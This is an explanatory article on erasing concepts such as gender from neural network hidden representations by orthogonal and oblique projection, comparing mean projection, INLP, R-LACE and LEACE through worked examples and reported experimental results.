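# Erasing a concept from hidden representations by orthogonal projection: side effects on other samples and tests against counterfactuals

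## What erasing a concept by projection means

Concept erasure by projection edits the vectors that a neural network computes between its input and output. Each vector is a long list of numbers that represents an input, such as a sentence or a photograph. A direction in the space of these vectors often correlates with a concept that a person could name, such as the gender of the person in a text, a symptom in a medical note, or the background of a picture. The method removes the part of each vector that lies along that direction and leaves the rest of the vector, the input, and the network's weights unchanged.

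### A classifier that guesses professions

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, gathered 397,340 English-language biographies of people in 28 occupations from a public crawl of the web. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In an example they made up, the classifier should predict "nurse" from text saying that a woman called Nancy graduated from Lehigh University and has experience with weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

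For each occupation, they then computed the true positive rate gap, which is the share of women the classifier labelled correctly minus the same share for men. For a recurrent neural network, this gap had a correlation of 0.82 with the proportion of women in the occupation, so the classifier tended to do better on women relative to men in occupations with a higher proportion of women. A recruiter who relied on such a tool would make existing imbalances worse, because when women are a minority in a job and the classifier misses them more often than men, they make up an even smaller share of the people it correctly finds.

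De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting first names and words like "she" and "Mr" before training. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation only fell to 0.74, because other words still carry information about gender.

If cleaning the text is not enough, one can instead edit the vector that the network computes from it. A classification network can be split into an encoder, which turns the biography into a vector, and a last layer, which turns the vector into a prediction. The vector is the biography's hidden representation (strictly, its hidden representation at that layer, since every layer computes one), and whatever takes it as input is called the downstream classifier. In BERT, the language model used in much of this work, the vector has several hundred coordinates, and none is labeled "gender". The working assumption is that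 gender still corresponds to a concept direction, a unit vector $v$ such that biographies of women tend to lie further along it than biographies of men.

That is an assumption, which Saillenfest (2026) calls the Linear Bias Hypothesis in *MUtE*. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) report in *Null It Out* that gender in a set of word vectors took up dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. The geometry is easiest to follow with a single $v$.

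To test whether a set of vectors still encodes gender, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts gender from the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the downstream classifier may not use it.

### The formula

Write $x$ for a hidden representation and $v\cdot x$ for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Because $v$ has length one, $v\cdot x$ is simply how far $x$ reaches along $v$. Erasure by orthogonal projection subtracts that much of $v$:

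$$x' = x - v\,(v\cdot x)$$

The new vector's coordinate along $v$ is $v\cdot x' = v\cdot x - (v\cdot v)(v\cdot x) = 0$, since $v\cdot v = 1$. Along any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, the subtracted term contributes nothing, so $u\cdot x' = u\cdot x$. Applying the formula a second time changes nothing. The projection also moves each sample the smallest distance that makes its coordinate along $v$ zero, which is the usual argument for projecting at a right angle.

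Zero is a convention, though. Nothing in a trained network guarantees that a coordinate of zero along $v$ stands for "no gender" or "no symptom". The general form sends every sample to a chosen coordinate $c$ instead:

$$x' = x - v\,(v\cdot x - c)$$

Now $v\cdot x' = c$ for every $x$, and setting $c = 0$ gives the first formula. The number $c$ is the coordinate along $v$ of a reference point, which may be the origin, the mean of all samples, or the mean of the samples without the concept. Changing the reference point shifts all erased vectors by the same amount. A new classifier trained on these vectors can compensate for the shift by adjusting its constant term, but an existing classifier can't do so without retraining.

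Whatever the value of $c$, two samples that differed only along $v$ become the same point, as intended. But $v$ is estimated from data, and if some feature other than gender has a component along it, the projection deletes that component too.

### Where the method came from, and its two uses

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied the idea to word embeddings, fixed tables that assign one vector to each word. Their table, which came from Google News articles, completed the analogy in their title in just that way. They took ten word pairs such as she–he and mother–father, computed the ten differences, and kept the direction that explained most of the variation among them as the gender direction $g$. Any word vector $w$ then splits into $(w\cdot g)g$ and a remainder. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they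 kept only the remainder, rescaled to length one; "queen" and "father" kept their gender. (Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler version whose goal was to take gender out of the embedding altogether.)

The edit removed less gender information than it seemed to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender lean before the edit, trained a nonlinear classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them, and used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent on unedited vectors. Removing one direction left stereotypically female words close together in the space, as they had been before the edit.

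Ravfogel and colleagues instead learned the directions from labelled data, one after another, in a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They also moved the projection from word tables into networks, placing it between a trained encoder and its last layer. One of their tests used the biography classifier. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, later replaced the repeated training with a single formula.

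One of the two purposes they name for erasure is to prevent a model from using a concept, such as gender in hiring. For this purpose, it is legitimate to retrain the last layer after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder and fit a new final layer (a refitted classifier) to the erased vectors.

The other purpose is to find out whether a model uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how well the model still predicted words. A linear probe could predict a word's coarse part of speech with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Erasing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94 per cent to 62. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90, so the loss depended on which directions were removed.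 A probe could also predict the beginnings of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy (always guessing the most common class gives 59), yet erasing them left word prediction at 94 per cent. BERT's last layer evidently contains this information even though word prediction doesn't depend on it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure, although six data points are weak evidence.

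The classifier has to stay frozen for this diagnostic, because a retrained one might find another way to reach the same answer. But a frozen classifier is sensitive to every change the edit makes to the vector, including changes unrelated to the concept.

### Three aims

People who say that a projection "removes" a concept may mean any of three things.

Erasing a concept may mean that no probe can predict it any more. The usual standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe does better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation meets this standard exactly when the samples with the concept and the samples without it have the same mean. The standard covers only linear probes, and only the population as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of projection to word vectors and reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100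 per cent to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent. They also point out that gender can be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among those of nurses.

A different wish is that samples without the concept stay as they were. If a hospital erases a symptom from the representations of its patients' notes, a patient who never had the symptom should get the same prediction as before. Bolukbasi and colleagues could protect "queen" by leaving it off the list of words to edit. A projection inside a network normally runs on every input, with no such list, and it moves every sample whose coordinate along $v$ differs from $c$. (With gender this aim sounds odd, since it is arbitrary which of the two classes should count as the one "without". It is natural for symptoms and image backgrounds.)

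In the strictest sense, erasing a concept means that the erased sample should match its true counterpart, the vector the network would have computed had the concept been absent from the input. The two inputs form a counterfactual pair, which means they differ only in the concept and whatever it causes. Elazar and colleagues use "counterfactual" differently, for erased vectors that no longer encode the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing a property from setting it to its counterfactual value by what an independent probe should output afterwards. For the number of a noun, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability after removal, and give the opposite number all the probability after a counterfactual edit.

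Even an eraser designed around counterfactuals may not meet this aim. Saillenfest's eraser moves both a sample and its counterfactual to the same point, which need not be where the concept-free vector originally was.

People understandably conflate these goals, because one projection achieves them all in a simple enough case. Suppose that the concept only shifts a vector along $v$, that all concept-free samples have the same coordinate $c$ along $v$, and that every other feature is equally common with and without the concept. Then projecting to $c$ leaves the concept-free samples unchanged, moves each remaining sample to its counterpart, and makes the two class means equal.

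Real data usually violate the last condition. For example, gender correlates with profession, and a symptom correlates with age or with other symptoms. These correlations can make the aims conflict. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a task label is associated with a sensitive attribute, an edit can make the attribute linearly unpredictable both over the whole population and within each task label only if it also destroys every linear trace of the task. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) describe a more mechanical conflict in a small network that stored two features as opposite ends of one axis. Deleting the direction of one feature reduced its detection to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the network's error in reconstructing the other.

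Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. They scored each method on how thoroughly it changed the property it targeted and how little it disturbed another one. Every method traded one against the other, and the two that removed a property were less reliable than those that set it to its counterfactual value. The study covered only one model and one grammatical task with two binary properties, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

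### An example with two coordinates

An example with two-coordinate representations shows the conflict. The first coordinate is the concept, and the second is a feature correlated with it. In the biographies, the first could be the strength of the cues that the person is a woman and the second the amount of clinical vocabulary, while the downstream classifier predicts whether the person is a nurse. Suppose the concept is correlated with the feature in the data but does not cause it.

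There are two equally large classes. Samples with the concept have the mean (6, 4), and samples without it have the mean (2, 1). The difference of the means is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the concept direction

$$v = (0.8,\ 0.6).$$

The direction $v$ is taken from the class means because Belrose and colleagues showed that linear guardedness requires those means to be equal, so the projection has to remove the difference between them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one projection of this kind with 35 rounds of the iterative procedure on word vectors. The single projection guarded gender about as well and disturbed the words' neighbourhoods less.

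The frozen classifier's score is the second coordinate minus 2, and a positive score means yes. Three samples are enough to test any edit:

| Sample | Representation | What it is | Coordinate along $v$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4) | a typical sample with the concept | 7.2 | 2 | yes |
| B | (2, 4) | the counterfactual of A without the concept | 4.0 | 2 | yes |
| C | (2, 1) | a typical concept-free sample | 2.2 | −1 | no |

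B keeps A's clinical vocabulary because the concept did not cause it. B is therefore unusual for its class, which averages only 1 on the feature, but it is still a sample without the concept.

This classifier does not use the concept. Its score depends only on the second coordinate, and A and B both score 2. The concept effect, which is the change in output between the two members of a counterfactual pair, is therefore 2 − 2 = 0. An edit that removed only the concept would leave all three outputs unchanged.

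In this example, linear guardedness requires the two class means to coincide after the edit. Leaving concept-free samples unchanged requires B to stay at (2, 4) and C at (2, 1). To match its counterpart, A must move to (2, 4), a step of (−4, 0) that does not change the clinical-vocabulary coordinate. But the direction $v$ has a component of 0.6 along that coordinate, and the classifier's score depends only on that coordinate.

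## Choosing the direction to remove

The direction in the example came from the two class means. Other estimators can give quite different directions on the same data. Most need only representations labeled for whether the concept is present, but averaging over counterfactual pairs requires the pairs, which are much harder to obtain.

| Method | How it finds what to remove | Directions removed (two classes) | Guarantee |
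|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Subtracts one class mean from the other | 1 | Linear guardedness |
| Single probe | Takes the weights of one trained linear probe | 1 | Disables that probe, but perhaps not the next |
| INLP | Trains a probe, removes its weights, repeats | 1 per round, often dozens | None for a fixed number of rounds |
| R-LACE | Pits a projection against a probe during training | Usually 1 | Linear guardedness, if the training finds the optimum |
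| LEACE | Uses the class means and the covariance | 1 | Linear guardedness with the smallest average edit |
| Pair difference | Averages the differences within counterfactual pairs | 1 | None about probes |

### Why the class means have to be equal

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes mean projection, which uses the difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ between the mean $\mu_1$ of the samples with the concept and the mean $\mu_0$ of the samples without it. The method scales $\delta$ to length one and removes each representation's component along it. A concept with $n$ classes requires $n-1$ such differences. After the projection, the class means are equal, which Belrose and colleagues proved is the condition for linear guardedness.

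A linear probe computes $w\cdot x + b$, and training minimises a loss that is convex in this output, such as the log loss of logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class mean. If both classes have the same mean $\mu$, the probe's loss is therefore at least the loss from giving every sample the output $w\cdot\mu + b$, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant output.

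Now suppose the means differ. Let $z$ be 1 for samples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the share of samples with the concept. Under log loss the best constant guess has $w = 0$ and predicts the probability $p$ for everyone. The slope of the expected loss with respect to $w$ at that point is

$$E[(p - z)\,x] = p\,E[x] - p\,\mu_1 = -p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

Because $\delta$ is not zero, the slope isn't either, so giving the probe a small weight in the direction of $\delta$ lowers its loss. A linear probe can therefore do better than the constant guess.

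An orthogonal projection along a unit vector $v$ changes the difference of the means from $\delta$ to $\delta - v(v\cdot\delta)$, which is zero only if $v$ points along $\delta$. So a single orthogonal projection can give linear guardedness only if it removes the direction of $\delta$.

Here, "no better than a constant guess" refers to the loss. It need not hold for accuracy, which is not a convex function of the probe's output. Suppose ten samples of one class all sit at 0 on some axis, while nine samples of the other class sit at 1 and a tenth sits at −9. Both classes have mean 0, so logistic regression does no better on loss than a constant guess, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 samples correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head* acknowledges this weakness of using means, which a few outliers can pull away from where most of the class lies. The paper offers a variant that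 replaces each mean with a Tukey median, a higher-dimensional version of the median, and proves a lower bound on how many mistakes a linear classifier must then make. The exact Tukey median takes too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so the paper recommends means in practice.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Instead of taking means, one can train a linear probe to predict the concept and remove the probe's weight vector. This vector may differ from the direction in which the concept moves a representation, because the weights also depend on how much the samples scatter for other reasons.

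Suppose that within each class of the running example, the first coordinate (cues that the person is a woman) has variance 4, the second (clinical vocabulary) has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the scatter is bell-shaped and the same in both classes, the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, 3), found by dividing each coordinate of $\delta = (4, 3)$ by its variance. Gender still shifts the average more along the first coordinate, but the probe gives three times as much weight to clinical vocabulary because that coordinate is less noisy.

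Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain the difference between reading and writing directions with a simple model from earlier work. A representation is $\alpha s + \beta d$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the concept is present, $s$ is the direction in which the network writes it, and $\beta d$ is a distractor, meaning noise or unrelated content. Recovering $\alpha$ requires a reading direction $w$ with $w\cdot s = 1$ and $w\cdot d = 0$, which cancels the distractor. The choice of $w$ therefore depends on $d$, while $s$ does not. One should use the reading direction to detect whether the concept is present, and move the representation along the writing direction to find out how the output responds when the concept varies.

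Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far apart the two directions are in image classifiers. They estimated the writing direction by regressing the representation on the concept label, whereas a probe predicts the label from the representation. The result is the covariance of the representation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is again the difference of the class means.

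One experiment used images with artificially added concepts: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness on X-rays of children's hands, and a class-defining part on synthetic birds. The difference between an image's representations with and without the concept gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a common linear probe) were. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected, since it is trained to do so.

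The choice of direction also mattered for repairing a model. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 to ignore the timestamp direction and measured what fraction of the evidence for its predictions still came from the timestamp. The fraction was 0.62 before the repair, 0.54 after it with the best of four probe directions, and 0.26 with the difference of means. In a ResNet18, the fraction barely changed with any direction (0.30 before, 0.28 or 0.29 after), so a better direction does not guarantee a better repair.

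The difference of means can also give the wrong direction when another feature is correlated with the concept. In the model above, the distractor averages out because it is independent of whether the concept is present. Clinical vocabulary in the running example is correlated with gender, so it shifts the difference of means. The concept itself moves a representation along (1, 0), as samples A and B show, but the difference of means points along (0.8, 0.6). Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concept directions to future work.

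### Removing one probe after another

Removing a probe's weight vector may not guard the concept either. In the version of the example with uneven scatter, projecting along (1, 3) reduces the distance between the class means from 5 to about 2.8, which is plenty for a second probe to work with. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the step. Their iterative nullspace projection (INLP) runs as follows:

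1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project all representations orthogonally along the probe's weight vector, so that the probe gives every sample the same output.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. It can use only directions perpendicular to the ones already gone.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class, and combine all the steps into one projection matrix.

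The name comes from the nullspace of a probe, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For classification tasks, Ravfogel and colleagues refine the method by training each round's probe only on samples from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses. This helps remove gender information within each profession as well as across the whole dataset.

Each round deletes one dimension for a two-class concept and can delete more for a concept with many classes. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would delete the only remaining direction and collapse every sample to the same point. Real networks have more dimensions, but repeated rounds can still delete many of them. When Belrose and colleagues applied 20 rounds to parts of speech in BERT, with 18 classes, the representation lost 360 of its 768 dimensions, and a probe still predicted part of speech more accurately than always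 guessing the most common class.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compares mean projection with INLP and shows how far side effects can be avoided. On word vectors with two gender classes, a single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. After the full 35 rounds, INLP had changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of a random set of words, against 8 for mean projection.

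INLP raised the correlation between the vectors and human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. But one mean projection followed by 34 random ones reached 0.478 on average, so the gain seems to come from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. INLP did better in one test on BERT's representations of biographies, where 300 rounds reduced the gender gap in a refitted classifier by 64.3 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for mean projection.

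### How removal damages correlated features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use a feature correlated with the concept even when that feature does not improve the probe's accuracy. This is a stronger objection to probe-based methods than the expected problem of probes using correlated features that make them more accurate.

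Their setting is as favourable to the probe as possible, because concept features and task features occupy separate coordinates and the concept features alone separate the two concept classes perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest samples. Suppose the nearest samples are (1, 0.5) with the concept and (−1, −0.5) without it, where the first coordinate is the concept and the second a task feature. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies both correctly with a margin of 1, but a probe along (1, 0.5) does so with a margin of about 1.12. Training picks the wider margin, so the probe puts weight on the task feature.

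In general, tilting the probe by a small angle $\theta$ towards the task feature shrinks the concept's contribution to the margin by a fraction of roughly $\theta^2/2$, while the task feature's contribution grows in proportion to $\theta$, so a small enough tilt increases the margin. The task feature only needs to predict the concept on the samples nearest the boundary, because all other samples have larger margins. Projecting along the tilted direction then mixes the concept into the task coordinate, and Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo the mixing. With enough rounds, the projection can destroy everything in the representation.

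They tested this on four text tasks, each with a concept that correlated with the label:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept;
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept;
- whether a tweet's sentiment is positive, with the author's race as the concept;
- whether a synthetic sentence contains a number word, with the sentence's length as the concept.

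The test needed a classifier that did not use the concept, so that removing the concept should change nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained each classifier only on samples with the same concept value, then froze it. They then ran INLP on datasets in which the concept and task labels agreed for anywhere from half of the samples (no correlation) to nearly all of them.

On the synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, at every level of correlation. It fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to random guessing at every level except zero correlation. On the two Twitter tasks, it ended below 60 per cent.

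Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest stopping when task accuracy drops, which happened around the seventh round on synthetic sentences whose two labels agreed 80 per cent of the time. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than before the erasure, so a classifier that had originally ignored the concept now relied on it.

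This result weakens the case for using INLP as a diagnostic. Elazar and colleagues took a drop in BERT's word prediction after erasure as evidence that BERT used the erased property, but the classifiers here lost accuracy even though they did not use the concept. Comparing against random directions does not solve this problem, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of the correlated feature.

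The probe is partly responsible for the damage. Its direction can tilt further than necessary, and INLP then goes on deleting dimensions. But mean projection, which uses no probe, also removes clinical vocabulary from the running example. If a feature's average differs between the two classes, any eraser that satisfies the equal-means condition must remove that difference, whatever caused it. A better estimator can avoid the excess damage but must still remove this difference.

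### R-LACE and LEACE

In 2022 some of the researchers behind INLP proposed R-LACE, which replaces the sequence of probes with a probe and an orthogonal projection trained against each other. Gradient descent alternates between updating the probe to minimize its loss in predicting the concept and updating the projection to maximize that loss. For two classes and a single direction, the equal-means condition gives the solution under log loss. The probe's loss is highest when it can do no better than a constant guess, and among orthogonal projections that remove one direction, only the one that removes $\delta$ achieves that. In practice gradient descent gets near the optimum but isn't guaranteed to reach it. Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on gender in BERT's biography vectors and found that R-LACE came close to complete linear erasure with a small edit, whereas INLP did not.

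LEACE, their own method, gets there exactly and about a hundred times faster. It looks for the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that makes the class means equal and moves the samples as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The solution is

$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is now the mean of all samples. Reading from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean. Then $W$, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that it has variance 1 in every direction. $P$ picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the whitened difference of the class means. Finally $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. For a concept with $k$ classes LEACE removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so it took only 17 for the parts of speech on which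 INLP spent 360.

With two classes the formula simplifies. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of all samples together, and let $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Multiplying out gives

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{w\cdot(x - \mu)}{w\cdot\delta}.$$

LEACE uses both directions from the discussion of probes. It moves each sample along $\delta$, the difference of means, until the sample reaches the plane $w\cdot x' = w\cdot\mu$, where $w$ is the weight vector of a least-squares probe. Unless $w$ and $\delta$ are parallel, the samples meet the plane at a slant, so LEACE is an oblique projection.

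This may seem odd, since an orthogonal projection moves every point to the nearest point of the plane it lands on. That is true of a given plane. But the equal-means condition only says which direction the projection must delete. It leaves the landing plane free, and a tilted plane can be closer to the data on average. (SPLINCE, a later method, uses this freedom to protect a chosen feature.)

Belrose and colleagues give a small example with four equally common samples. Those with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and those without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so erasure has to remove the information about the concept from the second coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which moves the samples by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which contains no information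 about the concept but helps predict the original second coordinate, so the mean squared distance is only 1.

If the running example has round scatter, equal in both classes, $w$ and $\delta$ are parallel, and LEACE is the orthogonal projection along $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ about the overall mean (4, 2.5), whose coordinate along $v$ is 4.7. Samples A and C both land on (4, 2.5), and B, the counterfactual of A, also moves, from (2, 4) to (2.56, 4.42). With the uneven scatter, A and C still land on (4, 2.5), but B moves in the opposite direction, to (1.23, 3.42), because its rich clinical vocabulary now counts more heavily as a sign of the concept. Over the whole population, the mean squared move is 8.17 for LEACE, compared with 9.17 for the orthogonal projection.

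Evidence from larger models suggests that LEACE's smaller edit does less harm. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how many bits per byte the models then needed to predict text (fewer is better). LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits before erasure and 1.73 after LEACE. SAL, an orthogonal method that amounts to mean projection for two classes, raised the figure to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from using token frequencies alone. SAL also lacks the constant shift that keeps the overall mean in place, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of LEACE's oblique projection.

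The choice of eraser can change a scientific conclusion too. When the same authors repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

Unlike an orthogonal projection about the origin, an oblique projection can lengthen a vector. In some models, erasing this way at every layer made the vectors grow until the computation failed. Blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the growth solved the problem. This preserves the guarantee because any such blend still makes the class means equal.

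### Averaging over counterfactual pairs

All the methods so far compare groups of different inputs. If counterfactual pairs are available, one can instead subtract the representation of the concept-free member of each pair from that of its partner and average the differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction with a similar calculation on word pairs.

In the running example, A − B is (4, 0), so the pair direction is (1, 0). The difference of class means is A − B plus (0, 3), the amount by which clinical vocabulary differs between the groups for reasons other than gender. The two estimates agree only when the added vector is zero or points the same way as A − B. They agree, for example, when chance alone determines which inputs have the concept.

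Projecting out (1, 0) leaves clinical vocabulary unchanged and maps A and B to the same point. It does not produce linear guardedness, because the class means still differ by 3 on the second coordinate and a probe can still guess gender from clinical vocabulary. A company that wants to keep gender out of hiring decisions might consider this a failure, but the erasure should work this way for a researcher who wants to know whether the classifier responds to gender itself.

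### Checking with new probes

The guarantees of mean projection and LEACE hold exactly only for the samples used to compute the means and covariances, so an eraser should also be tested on held-out data. The usual test is to train new probes on erased training data, score them on erased held-out data, and compare the result with always guessing the most common class. It helps to try more than one kind of linear probe, because a threshold can succeed where logistic regression learns nothing, and to repeat the test within each task class. If a linear probe clearly beats the constant guess, the likely causes are too few samples, outliers, or a difference between the training and held-out data.

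A nonlinear probe will often still identify the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head*, a small neural network identified gender from word vectors with 81.6 per cent accuracy after a single mean projection, slightly less than after 35 rounds of INLP. Making the class means equal can leave other differences between the distributions. If one class forms a tight cluster and the other a ring around it, their means coincide, but a nonlinear probe can separate them by distance from the centre.

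*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) addresses this failure of linear methods with LEOPARD, which is still an orthogonal projection but is chosen to make the entire distributions of the classes match. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with the kernel used, is zero only when they are identical. The minimisation may leave the class means slightly different, so one version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The user decides how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

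Even a linear probe's accuracy can be misleading. Kumar and colleagues point out that a probe might predict the concept from correlated task features when the representation contains nothing that the concept caused. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the eraser missed the concept, and chance accuracy may mean that the eraser also removed the task features. To avoid this ambiguity, they recommend also applying the eraser to a classifier known not to use the concept and checking whether the classifier starts to use it. The classifier in the running example is suitable for this test.

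## Measuring the effect on a downstream classifier

The classifier in the running example does not use the concept, so any change in its outputs after erasure is a side effect. For a frozen linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact size of that change.

### The score of a frozen classifier

Let the score be $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ now stands for the classifier's weights instead of a probe's. Erasure replaces $x$ with $x' = x - v\,(v\cdot x - c)$, so the score changes by

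$$f(x') - f(x) = w\cdot(x' - x) = -(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x - c).$$

The score changes only if the classifier gives some weight to the direction $v$ and the sample's coordinate along $v$ differs from $c$. The factor $w\cdot v$ is the same for every sample, and we can compute it from the classifier's weights before erasing anything. If the classifier has several classes, each with its own weight vector, its prediction depends on the differences between their scores. Erasure changes class $j$'s score minus class $k$'s by $-((w_j - w_k)\cdot v)(v\cdot x - c)$.

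The classifier in the example has $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -2$, so $w\cdot v = 0.6$. Sample A, the typical biography of a woman, has $v\cdot x = 7.2$. With the origin as the reference point, $c = 0$ and the projection moves A from (6, 4) to (0.24, −0.32). A's score changes by −0.6 × 7.2 = −4.32, from 2 to −2.32, so the answer to "is this person a nurse?" changes from yes to no. Although the classifier's weight on the concept coordinate is zero, the score fell because $v$ has a component along the clinical vocabulary coordinate, which the classifier uses.

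Sample B, the counterfactual of A, has a smaller coordinate along $v$, so its score falls less, from 2 to −0.4. A and B had equal scores before the edit and now differ by 1.92, so the erasure has made the classifier sensitive to gender. Kumar and colleagues observed the same failure with INLP.

### When nonlinear layers follow

If the edit takes place at an earlier layer, the downstream classifier is the whole rest of the network, and no single $w$ describes it. For a very small edit the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ takes the place of $w$. For a full projection, one has to average the gradient along the straight path from $x$ to $x'$:

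$$f(x') - f(x) = -(v\cdot x - c)\int_0^1 v\cdot\nabla f(x_t)\,dt,\qquad x_t = x - t\,v\,(v\cdot x - c).$$

The sensitivity to $v$ now varies from sample to sample. It can be zero at $x$ but large further along the path, for example where a unit that was off at $x$ switches on. The effect therefore can't be determined from the weights alone, and one has to run the edited vectors through the network.

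Later layers can also rebuild the concept. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was in the second half of the network. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of the concept, which later layers can presumably make linear again. A weak effect from an edit in an early layer may therefore mean only that the network recovered the concept.

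The edited vector may also lie where no real input would put it. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that natural representations concentrate near a lower-dimensional surface. They predict that, of two edits with the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays on the surface does less damage to other concepts. Their eraser follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe but keeps only the part along directions in which the nearest natural representations vary. It also limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours.

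In tests on 13 language models and 40 attributes of face images, adding this procedure after INLP or LEACE made the erased concept harder for probes to recover and did little harm to other concepts. Avitan and colleagues measure the first result as *leakage*, which is how well a probe still predicts the erased concept, and the second as *surgicality*, which is how well probes still predict a set of control concepts. These results are decent support for the prediction, but probes can still predict a control concept even when erasure changes a frozen network's answers.

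### Refitted classifiers

Refitting the classifier repairs part of the damage. After projection to the origin, A and C (the typical concept-free sample) both lie at (0.24, −0.32), while B lies at (−1.2, 1.6). A refitted classifier can move its threshold so that it classifies B as positive again, but no classifier can tell A from C any more.

How much refitting can recover depends only on the projection's kernel, the set of vectors it maps to zero. In the example, the kernel consists of all multiples of (4, 3). Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes the same predictions, and so has the same loss, after either of two projections with the same kernel, even if one is orthogonal and the other oblique.

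For example, an oblique projection that moves each sample along (4, 3) until its first coordinate is zero sends A and C to (0, −0.5) and B to (0, 2.5). The orthogonal projection keeps only the coordinate along (−0.6, 0.8), which is −0.4 for A and C and 2 for B. The second coordinates after the oblique projection are 1.25 times these values, so a classifier refitted after the oblique projection can use 0.8 times the weight and give the same scores as one fitted after the orthogonal projection.

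The general proof works the same way. If two samples coincide after one projection, their difference lies in the shared kernel, so they also coincide after the other. An invertible linear map therefore turns one set of erased vectors into the other, and refitting the weights can compensate for that map. The theorem assumes that the classifier depends on the vector only through its dot product with the weights, and that the loss has a single minimum. The loss of unregularized logistic regression has no minimum when the training data are perfectly separable, because larger weights can always lower it further. Perfect separation can easily occur with hundreds of coordinates and few samples.

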